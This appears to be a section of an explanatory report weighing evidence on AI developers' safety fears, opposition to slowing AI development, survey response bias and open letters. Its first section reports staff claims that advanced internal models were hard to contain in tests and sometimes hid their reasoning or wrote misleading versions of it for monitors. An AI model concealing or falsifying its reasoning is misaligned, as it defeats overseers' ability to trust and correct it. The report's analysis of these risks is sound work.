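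### What company staff fear

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had become difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

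The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access to what they produce. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down even when that was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

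Researchers with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear is more direct evidence than the July statement that competition weakens precautions, but it is about future decisions. The emails described earlier, in which OpenAI executives reportedly put release dates ahead of monitoring, are better evidence because they concern a decision already made.

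A few senior people have given similar warnings under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, told people he shared the fear of AI rapidly improving itself.

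Such warnings are credible because these people know the technology and have little to gain by alarming their employers' customers. But even a long list of worried experts doesn't show what share of the field is worried.

### Who opposes slowing down

Belrose, Leicht, and Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objections are described earlier, take AI risk seriously. They object to slowing down but don't dispute the value of testing.

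In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some may have been thinking of films about killer robots rather than their colleagues' warnings, so the figure doesn't show how many reject the argument that rushing AI development makes catastrophe more likely.

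Officials in the two leading AI countries openly oppose a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted one because he fears it would give China an advantage. Gao Wen, the Chinese government adviser, has rejected American calls to slow down. Both object on grounds of national advantage, a position they could hold without believing that fast development is safe, as long as they think falling behind would be worse. But in the poll Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

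### Who answers, who signs and who gains

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, and 35% of those who did wanted slower progress. If 25% of the nonrespondents wanted the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 26%; if 45% did, it would be about 43%. The true share could therefore lie well outside the range that a normal margin of error suggests.

To limit bias from who chose to participate, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find and didn't reveal the exact topic in the invitation, according to its *FAQ*. Only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists didn't dominate the sample. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this bias in the results and found none large enough to matter much.

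The survey's sample may still be biased. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because of how the survey framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. If other sceptics declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey overstated concern. Even so, it found no majority for slower progress, which makes it harder to argue that a consensus existed in 2023.

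Open letters have a worse version of this problem, because only people who agree sign them. *Pacing the Frontier* has signatures from 1,171 employees, but nobody recorded how many of their colleagues read it and declined. Anthropic employees who signed after their chief executive also risked little. Mills' sources took a bigger risk, because employees can lose their jobs for talking to reporters. Those who talk anyway are probably more worried than colleagues who don't.

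Companies can benefit from a slowdown too. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks whether the calls for one from Amodei, Altman and Musk amount to "a strategic retreat". A joint limit on speed could protect the leading companies from smaller challengers and let them spend less on computing power. But it could also reduce their revenue, and employees who own shares could lose money. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, whatever their executives say.

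Opponents of a slowdown have interests of their own. An American president gains from a booming industry, and a Chinese adviser has reason to reject a limit that might leave his country permanently behind. The most informative statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interests, such as an employee's warning about their employer's product.

### How much agreement there is on each claim

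| Claim | Degree of agreement | Best source | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping or shortening checks makes a system more dangerous | Wide, though the evidence comes more from reports and statements than from surveys | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Häggström and others doubt that current tests can catch the worst dangers |
| Competition makes developers skip checks | Wide agreement that competition discourages slowing down alone, but less direct evidence about skipped checks | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei thinks competition can also spread good safety practices |
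| Faster progress raises the total risk | Divided in 2023, with more support for slowing down in 2026 | Grace and colleagues for 2023 and Sandle for 2026 | Belrose and Leicht argue that a pause could increase the danger |
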